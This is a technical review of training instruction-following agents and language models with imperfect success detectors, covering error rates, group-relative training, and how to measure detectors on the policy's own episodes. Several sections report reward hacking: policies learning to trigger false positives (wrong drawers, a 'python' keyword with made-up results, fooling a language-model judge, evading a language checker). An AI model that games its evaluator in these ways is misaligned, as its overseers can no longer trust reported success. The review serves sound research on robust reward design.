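# Training agents with unreliable goal detectors: thresholds, abstention, ensembles, uncertainty penalties and human relabeling

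## Goal detectors and the two mistakes they make

A goal detector is a model or program that checks whether an artificial agent carried out its instruction. Engineers use goal detectors to train agents that follow instructions in ordinary language. These agents include robot arms, video-game characters and programs that operate a computer through its screen. Papers also call the detector a success classifier, a verifier, an evaluator or a judge.

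The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, a systematic form of trial and error. Its policy chooses each action based on the instruction and what the agent's cameras or screen currently show. One attempt at an instruction is called an episode. When an episode ends, the agent receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the actions taken in high-reward episodes more likely. Often the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the algorithm has no other information about what the instruction meant, so it trains the agent to do whatever gets a 1, even if the instruction meant something else.

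### Why a model hands out the reward

Reinforcement learning had many of its early successes in games, where a program already keeps the score. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent with many goals needs a reward for each, and that even in a simulator it is hard to write code that recognizes, say, a finished house. Desktop applications also rarely expose a machine-readable sign that a task is done, as *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) explains. A programmer can write a check that inspects an application's stored data, but such checks depend on logic specific to the task. *VeriCUA* (2026) lists these executable checks as one of the two usual sources of reward for computer-use agents. People could instead watch and label every episode, but *RoboReward*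 (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) names that labor, along with brittle hand-written rewards, as a main reason reinforcement learning has spread so little in real-world robotics.

The simplest learned goal detector is an image classifier for a single task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained one for most of their robot tasks, which included pushing a memory card into its slot. An operator steered the arm by hand to collect about 200 examples of the finished state and 1,000 of other states, which took around five minutes. The classifiers generally exceeded 95% accuracy on test data, and the team collected more examples where it found errors.

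A classifier like that works for only one instruction. Detectors based on similarity can cover many. A model converts the instruction and a picture or video into lists of numbers, and the reward is high when the two lists are close together. MineCLIP, introduced in *MineDojo* (2022) for the building game Minecraft, compares a written goal with a snippet of 16 video frames. However, high similarity does not always mean success. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) reports that a MineCLIP-style model gave similarly high rewards whenever the named object was in view, so an agent could earn them just by looking at it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, give the example of "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", which share nearly all their words but lead to very different outcomes. In their tests, similarity scores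 also stayed high when a video showed only half of the instructed sequence or showed the steps in the wrong order.

The most common goal detector is now a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text and answers a yes-or-no question from the engineer. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) used questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They first trained their model on human labels for about 547,000 episodes in a simulated household. Newer models can answer without special training, and Sumyk and Kosovan gave theirs only the instruction and the final screenshot. Other models grade progress, as *RoboReward* does on a scale from 1 to 5, and an engineer can turn the grade into a yes-or-no answer by choosing a cutoff.

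Detecting success is difficult for all of these models. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) observes that a computer-use agent's failure may show up in a single screenshot in the middle of a long run. The screenshots may also not capture the decisive fact.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts at "put the red block in the drawer", and 50 of them truly succeed. The base rate, the share of the policy's episodes that truly succeed, is 5%. A detector then goes through all 1,000:

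| | Detector counts as success | Detector counts as failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block truly in the drawer | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Block not in the drawer | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The 95 failures the detector counts as successes are false positives, and the 10 successes it counts as failures are false negatives, or missed successes. Recall is the share of true successes that the detector counts as successes, which is 40/50 = 0.8. The false-positive rate is the share of failures that it counts as successes, which is 95/950 = 0.1.

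Both rates sound respectable. But the policy learns from the left-hand column, and of the 135 rewarded episodes only 40 deserved it. That share is the precision, and it is 30%. In general

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

The damage comes from the low base rate: with nineteen failures for every success, a small fraction of the failures can outnumber most of the successes. If half of the episodes succeeded, the same detector would reward 400 successes and 50 failures, and its precision would be 89%. At a base rate of 5%, reaching 90% precision with the same recall would require a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. The base rate is usually low at the start of training, when the policy mostly fails.

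A false-positive rate of 0.1 is not pessimistic. On web tasks, Rosset and colleagues measured rates of at least 45% for WebVoyager and at least 22% for WebJudge, both established detectors. Their own, much more elaborate detector brought the rate close to zero.

Plain accuracy is misleading here. The detector in the table is right 89.5% of the time, but a detector that called every episode a failure would be right 95% of the time, and the agent would learn nothing from it. Du and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of failures correctly rejected. It is 0.85 in the example, and guessing scores 0.5. A closely related measure, J, is recall minus the false-positive rate. In the example, a success has an 80% chance of a reward and a failure has a 10% chance, so succeeding raises the chance of a reward by 70 percentage points and J is 0.7. When J is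 0, the reward carries no information, which can happen even with a capable model. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, tested a vision-language model on images from one simulated task, closing a faucet. The model made no errors when the robot arm was near the position it takes in expert demonstrations. When the arm was far from that position, the model recognized 20% of the successes and rejected 80% of the failures. Recall and the false-positive rate were both 0.2, so J was 0, and a robot that had closed the faucet was no more likely to earn a reward than one that had not.

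Most detectors compute a score for an episode, which earns the reward if the score is above a threshold. Baumli and colleagues varied the threshold on a fixed set of episodes and plotted precision against recall. Raising the threshold generally produces fewer false positives but more missed successes, so a recall or false-positive rate means little without its threshold.

### How an error becomes a habit

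A missed success mainly slows training, because the policy gets no reward for behavior that worked. Researchers such as Huang and colleagues hold that a false positive does more harm, partly because it reinforces the wrong behavior.

Suppose that early in training the robot drops the red block behind the drawer. The camera's last image shows an open drawer and an empty table, so the detector outputs a 1 for success. The training algorithm can't distinguish this 1 from one for a real success, so it makes every action that led to it a little more likely. In the next batch of episodes, the block lands behind the drawer more often, the detector makes the same mistake each time, and each mistake reinforces the behavior further. This is called exploitation, and it means that the policy learns to produce false positives because they are rewarded. It can happen without any intent to deceive. Exploitation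 requires errors that recur in situations the policy can learn to reach. If the detector's errors fell on failures purely at random, no kind of failure would be rewarded more than any other, so the policy would not learn to favor one.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for which behaviors become more frequent during training. Many training methods maximize the reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy under that objective multiplies each possible episode's old probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. Under gentle training, with a large β, a type of outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward is above the average over the episodes it competes with. It can therefore become more frequent without scoring higher than real success.

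In the red-block example, suppose all 95 false positives are blocks behind the drawer, and β makes a rewarded episode ten times as likely relative to an unrewarded one. True successes then rise from 5% of episodes to about 19%, while episodes with the block behind the drawer rise from 9.5% to 43%. The detector now marks 61% of episodes as successes, and its false-positive rate on the new policy's failures has risen from 10% to 53%, although the detector itself has not changed. Someone who checked only whether true success was rising would miss this problem.

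*CriticHack* found this pattern in practice. The researchers trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several, using rewards from a published visual reward model called Robometer. True success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed. In a block-stacking task, training raised the share of episodes with the wrong block on top from 20% to 69% in the arrangement where the researchers had predicted an increase, and eliminated such stacks in two others. The drawer result carried over to a physical arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training and 24.2% after.

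Agents other than robots can also exploit a detector's mistakes. *Gaia2 (2026)* describes an agent that learned during training to produce outputs that a language-model judge wrongly accepted, until the researchers added another check. But Baumli and colleagues saw no such exploitation when they trained agents in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone. True reward kept rising along with the detector's reward, and the gap between them stayed steady. Baumli and colleagues claim this only for the length of training they could run.

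### Training on groups

Much current work uses group-relative training, usually a method called GRPO. The agent attempts the same instruction several times, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others. An episode's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the episode's actions more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. If one episode in a group of eight earns a 1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is about +2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group, whether it failed or succeeded every time. Weak policies waste the most episodes this way. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, calculate that at a 10% success rate, with groups of eight, a robot needs 1.76 times as many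 episodes as it would if every group were useful. At the red-block rate of 5%, their formula gives almost three times as many. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, found that ordinary group-relative training kept only 20–40% of its groups on a set of unfamiliar robot tasks.

When successes are this rare, the whole update depends on the one or two rewarded episodes in a group, as *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) notes for agents that act over many turns. If the only rewarded episode is a false positive, it alone determines the direction of the update. In the red-block example, if attempts are independent, 66% of groups of eight contain no true success. With a perfect detector, none of those groups would change the policy. The red-block detector marks at least one episode as a success in more than half of them, so 38%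 of all groups contain only failures and still change the policy. These make up over half of all the groups that change the policy.

### What caution costs

Five measures make a detector harder to exploit, but each also reduces reward that is already scarce. If a stricter detector cut recall from 0.8 to 0.4 in the red-block example, the share of groups of eight with at least one rewarded true success would fall from 28% to 15%.

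A higher threshold rejects doubtful episodes. In *VLAW* (2026), for example, a robot's episode counted as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. But a higher threshold also rejects some real successes. With abstention, the detector gives no verdict when it is unsure, so the agent gets little or no reward for that episode. An ensemble combines several detectors, or several queries to one, and Rosset and colleagues suggest a majority vote over parallel runs. This multiplies the computation needed, and if the rule requires unanimity, a miss by any one detector or query cancels the reward for a real success. An uncertainty penalty reduces the reward more when the detector is less certain, so a real success of an unfamiliar kind gets less reward than it should. In relabeling, a person or another trusted source gives the true label of states that the policy has reached.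 This method takes the most human time. One training run in *CriticHack* took 5,040 episodes, and the purpose of a learned detector is to avoid labeling them all by hand.

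## Which detector errors do the most harm

Caution makes reward scarcer, so it helps only when the errors it prevents would have done more harm than the lost reward. Some detector errors slow learning, which a longer run can make up for, but others change what the policy learns to do. The number of errors matters less than whether the policy can learn to cause them. Most of the controlled evidence comes from language models trained on arithmetic and code, where a program can check every answer and researchers can add errors on purpose.

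### Random errors

Suppose the detector's errors are random, so that the recall is the same for every true success and the false-positive rate is the same for every failure. If s is the share of episodes that truly succeed, then

average reward = recall × s + false-positive rate × (1 − s) = false-positive rate + J × s.

In the red-block example this gives 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.135, which matches the 135 rewards per 1,000 episodes. The policy can't change the first term, so it can only increase its average reward by truly succeeding more often. Each extra point of success adds J points of reward. An algorithm that follows the slope of the average reward therefore moves in the same direction as it would with a perfect detector, but J times as fast. At J = 0 the slope is flat and learning stops. When J is negative, the detector rewards failures more often than successes, and training makes the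 policy worse.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes group-relative training, where the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average advantage of a success over a failure is J/σ. The red-block detector has a larger σ than a perfect detector would (0.34 against 0.22), so learning starts at 45% of the perfect detector's speed, not 70%. The 45% figure is for very large groups, and the same calculation for groups of eight gives 63%. The direction of learning still depends only on the sign of J. In this model, any positive J eventually brings true success close to 100%, so noise affects how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. If there is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, training instead settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a weaker signal leaves that point closer to the start.

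Rad and colleagues tried the theory on a small language model that wrote Python programs. They tested each program and then flipped verdicts at random, one answer at a time. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run and groups of eight.

| J | False-positive rate | Recall | Problems solved on the first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
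| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |

The results followed J closely, and the model lost nearly all its ability when J was only slightly negative. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy settings would have caught up with the clean one.

The two settings with J = 0.3 differ only in the kind of error. The model did better when the detector missed 70% of successes than when it rewarded 70% of failures. Rad and colleagues conclude that missed successes are easier to tolerate. They cite their analysis of late training, but it supports the opposite conclusion, because in it missed successes slow the final approach to perfect performance. The advantage probably arises early in training. When successes are rare, a detector without false positives seldom gives a reward, so σ is small and J/σ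 is large. At a 12.8% success rate and with groups of eight, learning starts about a quarter faster with this detector than with the one that rewards 70% of failures. Under the same formula, the order reverses once the policy succeeds more than half the time.

Another experiment on language models loosely fits this picture. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic until both solved most problems. When errors were random, neither false positives nor missed successes were always worse. At J = 0.5, one model reached 87.4% when all the errors were false positives and 80.0% when all were missed successes, while the other reached 82.2% and 84.1%, respectively.

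The harm also depends on whether errors fall on single episodes or on whole groups. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a language model on short Python exercises and reversed the test results of entire groups at random. Reversing 20% of groups lowered the final score by about 0.6 points from 89.0%, with an uncertainty range from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain. Reversing 30% lowered it by 2.0 points, and reversing 40% by 8.4. A reversed group pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction, but the larger number of correct groups outweighs it. Reversing single answers distorts the comparison within a group and seemed to do more damage. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 86.4% with single answers reversed and 89.1% with whole groups reversed, though the lower figure comes from only two runs.

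### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

These experiments drew new errors each time, so no particular wrong answer earned a reward reliably. Real detectors tend to repeat their mistakes. Egashira and colleagues studied this by giving a perfect arithmetic checker simple rules that made it wrong in predictable ways. One rule rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and another rewarded any answer containing "Certainly". Their smaller model, which had 1.7 billion parameters, gave these results on new problems after 500 updates:

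| Checker | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% |
| No errors | 85.6% |
| Rewards a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Rewards wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% |
| Rewards any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Rewards any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

The two words had such different effects because of the behavior that came with them. A model that learned to write "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, usually correctly. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every answer earned the same reward, and learning stalled. A model that learned to write "python" produced what looked like code, then a made-up result. Training strengthened this habit, which ruined the answers. A model with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

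To find out which errors are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases. For each phrase they measured how often the untrained model used it and whether answers containing it were more or less correct than average. They expressed the second quantity as a conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers containing the phrase. Four of the phrases show the range of outcomes:

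| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | True success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase that appeared with wrong answers destroyed performance, but a rarer one faded out because the model learned to answer correctly without it. Phrases that appeared with correct answers spread through the model's outputs and made its performance plateau. By analogy, the most dangerous false positive for a robot would be a failure that the untrained policy already produces fairly often and that interferes with real success, such as dropping the block behind the drawer.

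An error also has to reward something the policy is likely to produce, so the same detector can be safe for one policy and disastrous for another. When the checker rewarded any answer of a certain length, the models mostly had trouble hitting that length, and the error only delayed training. Another model never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that had ruined the others had no effect on it.

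Detector errors also do more harm when they are consistent. When the "python" rule applied to only 80% of the answers containing the word, learning was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the rule, and their progress stayed close to that with a perfect checker. This is probably because correct answers always earned the reward, so as the models improved, their usual answers earned more than answers with made-up results.

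Missing successes in a predictable pattern did much less harm. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. One model switched to Chinese and kept learning. The other inserted repeated English words that caused errors in the program identifying the language. Both recovered because they could find a form of success that the checker accepted. If a detector rejects every success on some instruction, there is no accepted form to find, and the policy can't learn that instruction from the reward.

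Measuring J before training does not reveal these dangers. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the true value with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model steadily toward answers that were too high or too low. J also changes as the policy changes. In the red-block example, making every rewarded episode ten times as likely lowers J from 0.70 to 0.45. The equation for average reward still holds at each moment, but the false-positive rate changes with the policy.

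### Evidence from instruction-following agents

Huang and colleagues compared rewards from vision-language models with a simple exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching situations it has not seen before, regardless of the instruction. They used three games with rare rewards: *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game; a Minigrid task, in which the agent must touch objects in several rooms in the right order; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. The detectors measured how similar an instruction was to either the current frame or a series of frames. The score combines success rates on the subtasks.

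| Reward added to the game's own | *Montezuma* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Detector using one frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Detector using several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| One-frame detector and bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Several-frame detector and bonus | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Agents with a detector did worse than agents with the bonus in every game, and worse than agents with no added reward. In Minigrid and Crafter, adding a detector to the bonus also lowered the score. Both Crafter detectors had about 98% precision on test recordings, so high precision on a fixed test set did not keep these agents from scoring lower.

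Detector errors may not explain the whole gap. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list of instructions suited Crafter poorly because it did not cover what to do when a zombie attacked. In a separate test on *Montezuma's Revenge*, they used the game's internal data to build a detector that made no mistakes. Agents rewarded by this detector still learned more slowly than agents with an exploration bonus, because the instructions described a longer route than the shortcut that the bonus led agents to find.

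That test also better isolates the effect of false positives. All the agents compared below received an exploration bonus, and their goal was to leave through a particular door. The sooner an agent starts earning rewards, the higher its learning score.

| Detector added to the bonus | Learning score | Runs reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| No errors | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small rewards for getting near each subgoal | 0.183 | 73.3% |
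| Rewards for subgoals in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

An accurate detector helped a little, but false positives did great damage. Agents that could earn rewards in any order kept walking toward the door without its key. Huang and colleagues point out that having no detector is like having one that misses every success, and that agents did better this way than with either faulty detector. This comparison depends on the exploration bonus, since agents with neither a detector nor a bonus never reached the goal.

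Another experiment started with an accurate detector and added one kind of error at a time. For missed successes, it removed the rewards from a percentage of the subgoals. For false positives, it kept every correct reward and added a one-time reward of 0.1 at locations covering the same percentage of the map. The false positives lowered the final score more. However, the same percentage produces far more false rewards than missing ones, because a map contains far more locations than subgoals.

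Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks, which have very rare rewards and long sequences of steps, may exaggerate the harm of false positives, and that rewarding a partly correct attempt can sometimes help an agent explore. They tested only fixed sequences of instructions. Their detectors relied on similarity scores, so the results may not apply to newer models prompted directly about success.

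### When false positives do little harm

Repeated false positives do not always lead to exploitation. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models on 250 Python exercises from a widely used collection. One version of the training used the original tests, about three per exercise, which let some wrong programs pass. The other used about a hundred extra tests per exercise and was otherwise identical. Zhang fixed the main analyses before collecting the data.

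The weak tests added 8.37 points to the reward during training but made almost no difference to the models' ability. Models trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher on new exercises, with an estimated upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. In the main experiment, about 48% of the rewarded false positives were programs with real bugs, and the rest came from problems with the tests or other technicalities. The share of false positives stayed the same throughout training, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs.

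The reason may be that the weak tests offered no trick that worked across exercises. In the largest category of false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different. A program that wrongly passes the tests for one exercise doesn't help with the next, whereas writing "python" worked on every arithmetic problem. Training length alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Zhang trained for 400 updates, while in Egashira and colleagues' experiments the checker that accepted near misses was rewarding almost every wrong answer after about 50. Still, Zhang makes no claims about longer runs or models larger than about 1.5 billion parameters.

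For agents, the main contrary evidence is the 2023 DeepMind study by Baumli and colleagues, in which agents kept improving at the true task throughout training. The wrong-drawer failures in *CriticHack* show that such improvement is not guaranteed, at least when the error involves a single behavior that a robot can repeat.

### Precision or J

Two pieces of advice from this research can conflict. Rad and colleagues recommend estimating J early, because more training can't fix a detector whose J is zero or negative. But choosing the detector with the highest J treats a one-point loss of recall and a one-point rise in the false-positive rate as equally bad. Huang and colleagues recommend giving rewards sparingly, which favors precision, and designed a stricter reward called BiMI for that purpose. Rad and colleagues' warning that false positives tend to do more damage than false negatives at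 the same J also favors precision.

Results from Plesner and colleagues seem to show that a judge's precision matters, though they do not draw that conclusion themselves. They trained the same language model with each of two other language models as the judge. Both judges had a recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision. The model trained with the smaller judge reached a best score of 70.4%, compared with 87.1% with the larger judge and 90.0% with real tests. The smaller judge's rewards kept rising while true performance fell. However, the poor performance could also have caused the lower precision, since a worse policy lowers a judge's precision.

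They also varied the two error rates separately, but that experiment could not settle the question either. Either error applied to a whole group and made all its rewards equal, which left nothing to learn from. Swapping the two error rates therefore kept the training signal essentially unchanged.

The choice between a lenient and a strict detector depends on whether the policy can exploit the errors. The table compares two detectors for the red-block task. The lenient one is from the earlier example, and the strict one misses more successes but rewards only 0.5% of failures. For random errors, the table shows the initial learning speed in groups of eight. The results for repeatable errors are based on the assumptions that the same kind of episode always gets the same verdict and that training makes every rewarded episode ten times as likely relative to unrewarded ones.

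| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| False-positive rate | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| J | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Precision at a 5% base rate | 30% | 81% |
| Random errors: speed compared with a perfect detector | 63% | 41% |
| Repeatable errors: true successes after training | 19% | 19% |
| Repeatable errors: false positives after training | 43% | 4% |

If the errors are random, the lenient detector is better because learning starts about 50% faster. If the errors are repeatable, true success reaches the same level with both detectors, but with the lenient one, 43% of episodes are rewarded failures. As training gets stronger under the same assumptions, unrewarded episodes disappear and true success approaches the detector's initial precision, which is 30% for the lenient detector and 81% for the strict one.

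Without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the outcome could be more extreme. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, group-relative training gradually concentrates on whichever correct method was most common at the start. The same reasoning should apply to every rewarded behavior, including repeatable false positives. With the lenient detector, blocks behind the drawer start at 9.5% of episodes and rewarded successes at 4%, so training would concentrate on the failures. With the strict detector, rewarded successes start at 2% and false positives at about 0.5%, so training would concentrate on the successes.

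The case for a strict detector weakens as the policy improves. At a base rate of 50%, the lenient detector's precision is already 89% and the strict detector's is 99%, but the strict detector still misses 60% of successes.

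## Measuring the detector on what the policy does

The harm a detector does depends on the episodes the policy produces, so an engineer has to measure the detector's errors on those episodes. A published accuracy figure comes from other episodes, usually with a different share of successes.

### Labeling a sample

The engineer draws episodes at random from the current policy, with the same instructions, starting positions and cameras as in training. A person then labels each one as a success or a failure without knowing the detector's verdict, because someone who knows that the detector gave a doubtful episode 0.95 will tend to agree with it. The labeler should have more information than the detector, such as a second camera or a look at the physical scene. In simulation, the simulator's record of what happened can replace the labeler. The engineer then counts the episodes in each of the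 four combinations of label and verdict.

Some episodes are hard to label even for people. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) had a robot fold socks and repeatedly struggled to judge the results by hand. For example, a sock folded twice into a Z was hard to recognize without depth information. Their success classifier, trained on 200 demonstrations and 700 hand-labeled attempts, still misclassified 10–20% of its validation data. It helps to write down what counts as success before labeling and to have a second person label part of the sample. The engineer can compute the rates twice, counting unclear episodes first as successes and then as failures. Discarding these episodes would probably make the detector look more accurate than it is, because it is likely to err most on them.

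Suppose the engineer labels 200 red-block episodes and the counts match the rates in the earlier example:

| | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 8 of 10 successes | 80% | 49–94% |
| False-positive rate | 19 of 190 failures | 10% | 6–15% |
| Precision | 8 of 27 accepted episodes | 30% | 16–48% |

These are Wilson intervals, which work better for small counts than the usual "plus or minus" formula. For an observed share p among n episodes, with z = 1.96, the limits are

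(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The two hundred labels include only ten successes, so the recall could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%.

A detector can produce no false positives in a sample and still have a substantial false-positive rate. Suppose it rejects all 60 failures in a sample. If its true false-positive rate were f, the chance of this result would be (1 − f)^60, which is 4.6% when f is 5%. At 95% confidence, the sample therefore rules out only rates above about 4.9%. For n failures with no false positives, this upper limit is approximately 3/n. In the red-block task, a false-positive rate of 5% would mean that failures earned more than half of the rewards. That task needs a rate of roughly 0.5% or lower for 90% precision, and ruling out higher rates takes about 600 labeled failures with no false positives.

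This arithmetic assumes independent episodes, but a detector tends to repeat its errors across eight attempts at the same instruction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on language models, cites a correlation of 0.53 between a math checker's errors on eight answers to one question. With a correlation of ρ, m episodes carry about as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, so those eight answers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent answers. If robot episodes behaved the same way, 60 failures from groups of eight would be equivalent to about 13 independent failures, and finding no detector errors among them would rule out only error rates above about 21%. It is therefore better to label one episode from each of many groups.

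### Random samples and accepted episodes

A random sample can estimate every rate, including the base rate, but most of its labels go to failures that the detector rejected. If the engineer mainly wants to know the precision, or which failures earn rewards, labeling only accepted episodes is more efficient. In the red-block task, labeling 100 accepted episodes would narrow the interval for precision to about 22–40%. These labels can't be used to estimate the recall or the false-positive rate, because they include no rejected episodes.

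An engineer can estimate all the rates by sampling accepted and rejected episodes separately and weighting the results by group size. Suppose the detector accepted 135 of 1,000 episodes and rejected 865. The engineer labels 100 from each group and finds 30 successes among the accepted episodes and one among the rejected. Each accepted episode in the sample represents 1.35 episodes, and each rejected one represents 8.65. The estimates are therefore 40.5 rewarded successes, 94.5 false positives, 8.65 missed successes and 856.35 correctly rejected failures. The recall is 40.5/49.15, or 82%, and the false-positive rate is 94.5/950.85, or 9.9%. Without the weights, the same labels would give a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 41%.

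This design estimates recall least reliably, because the estimate here depends on a single missed success. If the labeler had found none, estimated recall would be 100%, and if they had found three, it would be 61%. A better estimate needs many more labels from rejected episodes. Early in training, even a large sample may contain no successes. Human demonstrations can then provide a rough check, although the policy's own successes may look different from the demonstrations.

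### What a fixed test set leaves out

Developers usually test detectors on a fixed set of recordings, which tends to contain a far higher share of successes than early training does. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) tested success detection on 150 successful and 129 failed robot attempts. With that mix, the red-block detector would have a precision of 90%, compared with 30% in training.

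The published measure may also be the wrong one. Lee and colleagues ranked 22 models by the average distance between predicted and true progress on their five-point scale. Their 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model came first, with an average error of 0.67. If only a 5 earns a reward, the engineer needs to know how often an attempt that deserves a 4 gets a 5, and an average error doesn't show that. The overall average also hides differences between robots, since the same model's error was 1.39 on recordings of one two-armed robot.

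A narrow test set can miss a serious weakness. Lee and colleagues created artificial failures by pairing successful videos with other instructions or cutting the videos short. When they trained their 4-billion-parameter model without these examples, its error stayed at about 0.80 on one robot platform but rose from 0.85 to 1.45 on the full benchmark.

Fixed tests are still useful for choosing between detectors. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a detector's accuracy on held-out episodes and the performance of policies trained with it. But the held-out episodes came from the same three tasks used in training, which is the easiest case for such a test. For language models, Gupta and Joshi cite a coarser pattern, in which judges with at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse and those with at least 92% improved it.

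### Right motion, wrong object

Detectors for instruction-following agents can also ignore part of the instruction. For example, a detector may recognize that a robot picked up an object and put it down, but miss that it was the wrong object. Scoring the same video under the correct instruction and several wrong ones can reveal this. Chen and colleagues did this for 20 tasks and measured how much of the total score, after rescaling, went to the correct video-instruction pairs. Guessing would give 0.05 and perfect matching would give 1. Their method reached 0.42, and Robometer reached 0.15.

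*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports this error with RoboReward during online robot training. A robot arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack on a cluttered table and set it down. RoboReward supplied the rewards and ended an episode when it judged that the arm had succeeded. Before training, the policy succeeded 20% of the time.

| Detector | True positives | False positives | Precision | Success after training |
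|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward (4 billion parameters) | 6 | 45 | 12% | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 100% | 85% |

RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot handled an object other than the bowl. A second task was to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid. The untrained policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often accepted this. After training with RoboReward, the robot often dropped the corn into various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%. Training with Robometer raised the success rate to 70%.

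The counts in the table cover only accepted episodes, so they show precision but not recall or the false-positive rate. Robometer's 18 correct verdicts are compatible with a true precision as low as 85%. RoboReward's 12% precision may mean its verdicts were worse than random, because J is negative whenever precision is below the base rate. But a false positive ended the episode, perhaps before the robot had reached the bowl, so the base rate during training may have fallen below 20%. The bowl policy improved anyway, possibly because both detectors also rewarded partial progress at each step.

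Such a large difference would have been hard to predict from a test on recordings. On 100 recorded attempts at seven other tasks, Liang and colleagues measured an average recall of 0.63 and a false-positive rate of 0.31 for RoboReward, against 0.70 and 0.23 for Robometer. At a base rate of 20%, these rates imply precisions of 34% and 43%. The tasks and decision rules differed from those in training, so the test results can't be compared directly with the training results.

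RoboReward did help when Lee and colleagues used the larger, 8-billion-parameter version to train a different robot arm. The arm's success rate rose from 5% to 50% on one task and from 10% to 80% on another. When a person gave the rewards, it reached 75% and 90%. RoboReward, Robometer and TOPReward each do best on the benchmark built by their own developers, so engineers choosing among them need labels from their own task.

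### How errors change as the policy improves

Measurements of a detector made at the start of training can go out of date. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers. One verifier rejected 68% of the wrong math answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one, so its false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern. The weaker models' answers had more surface errors, such as self-contradictions, while the stronger models tended to build a consistent argument on an early mistake.

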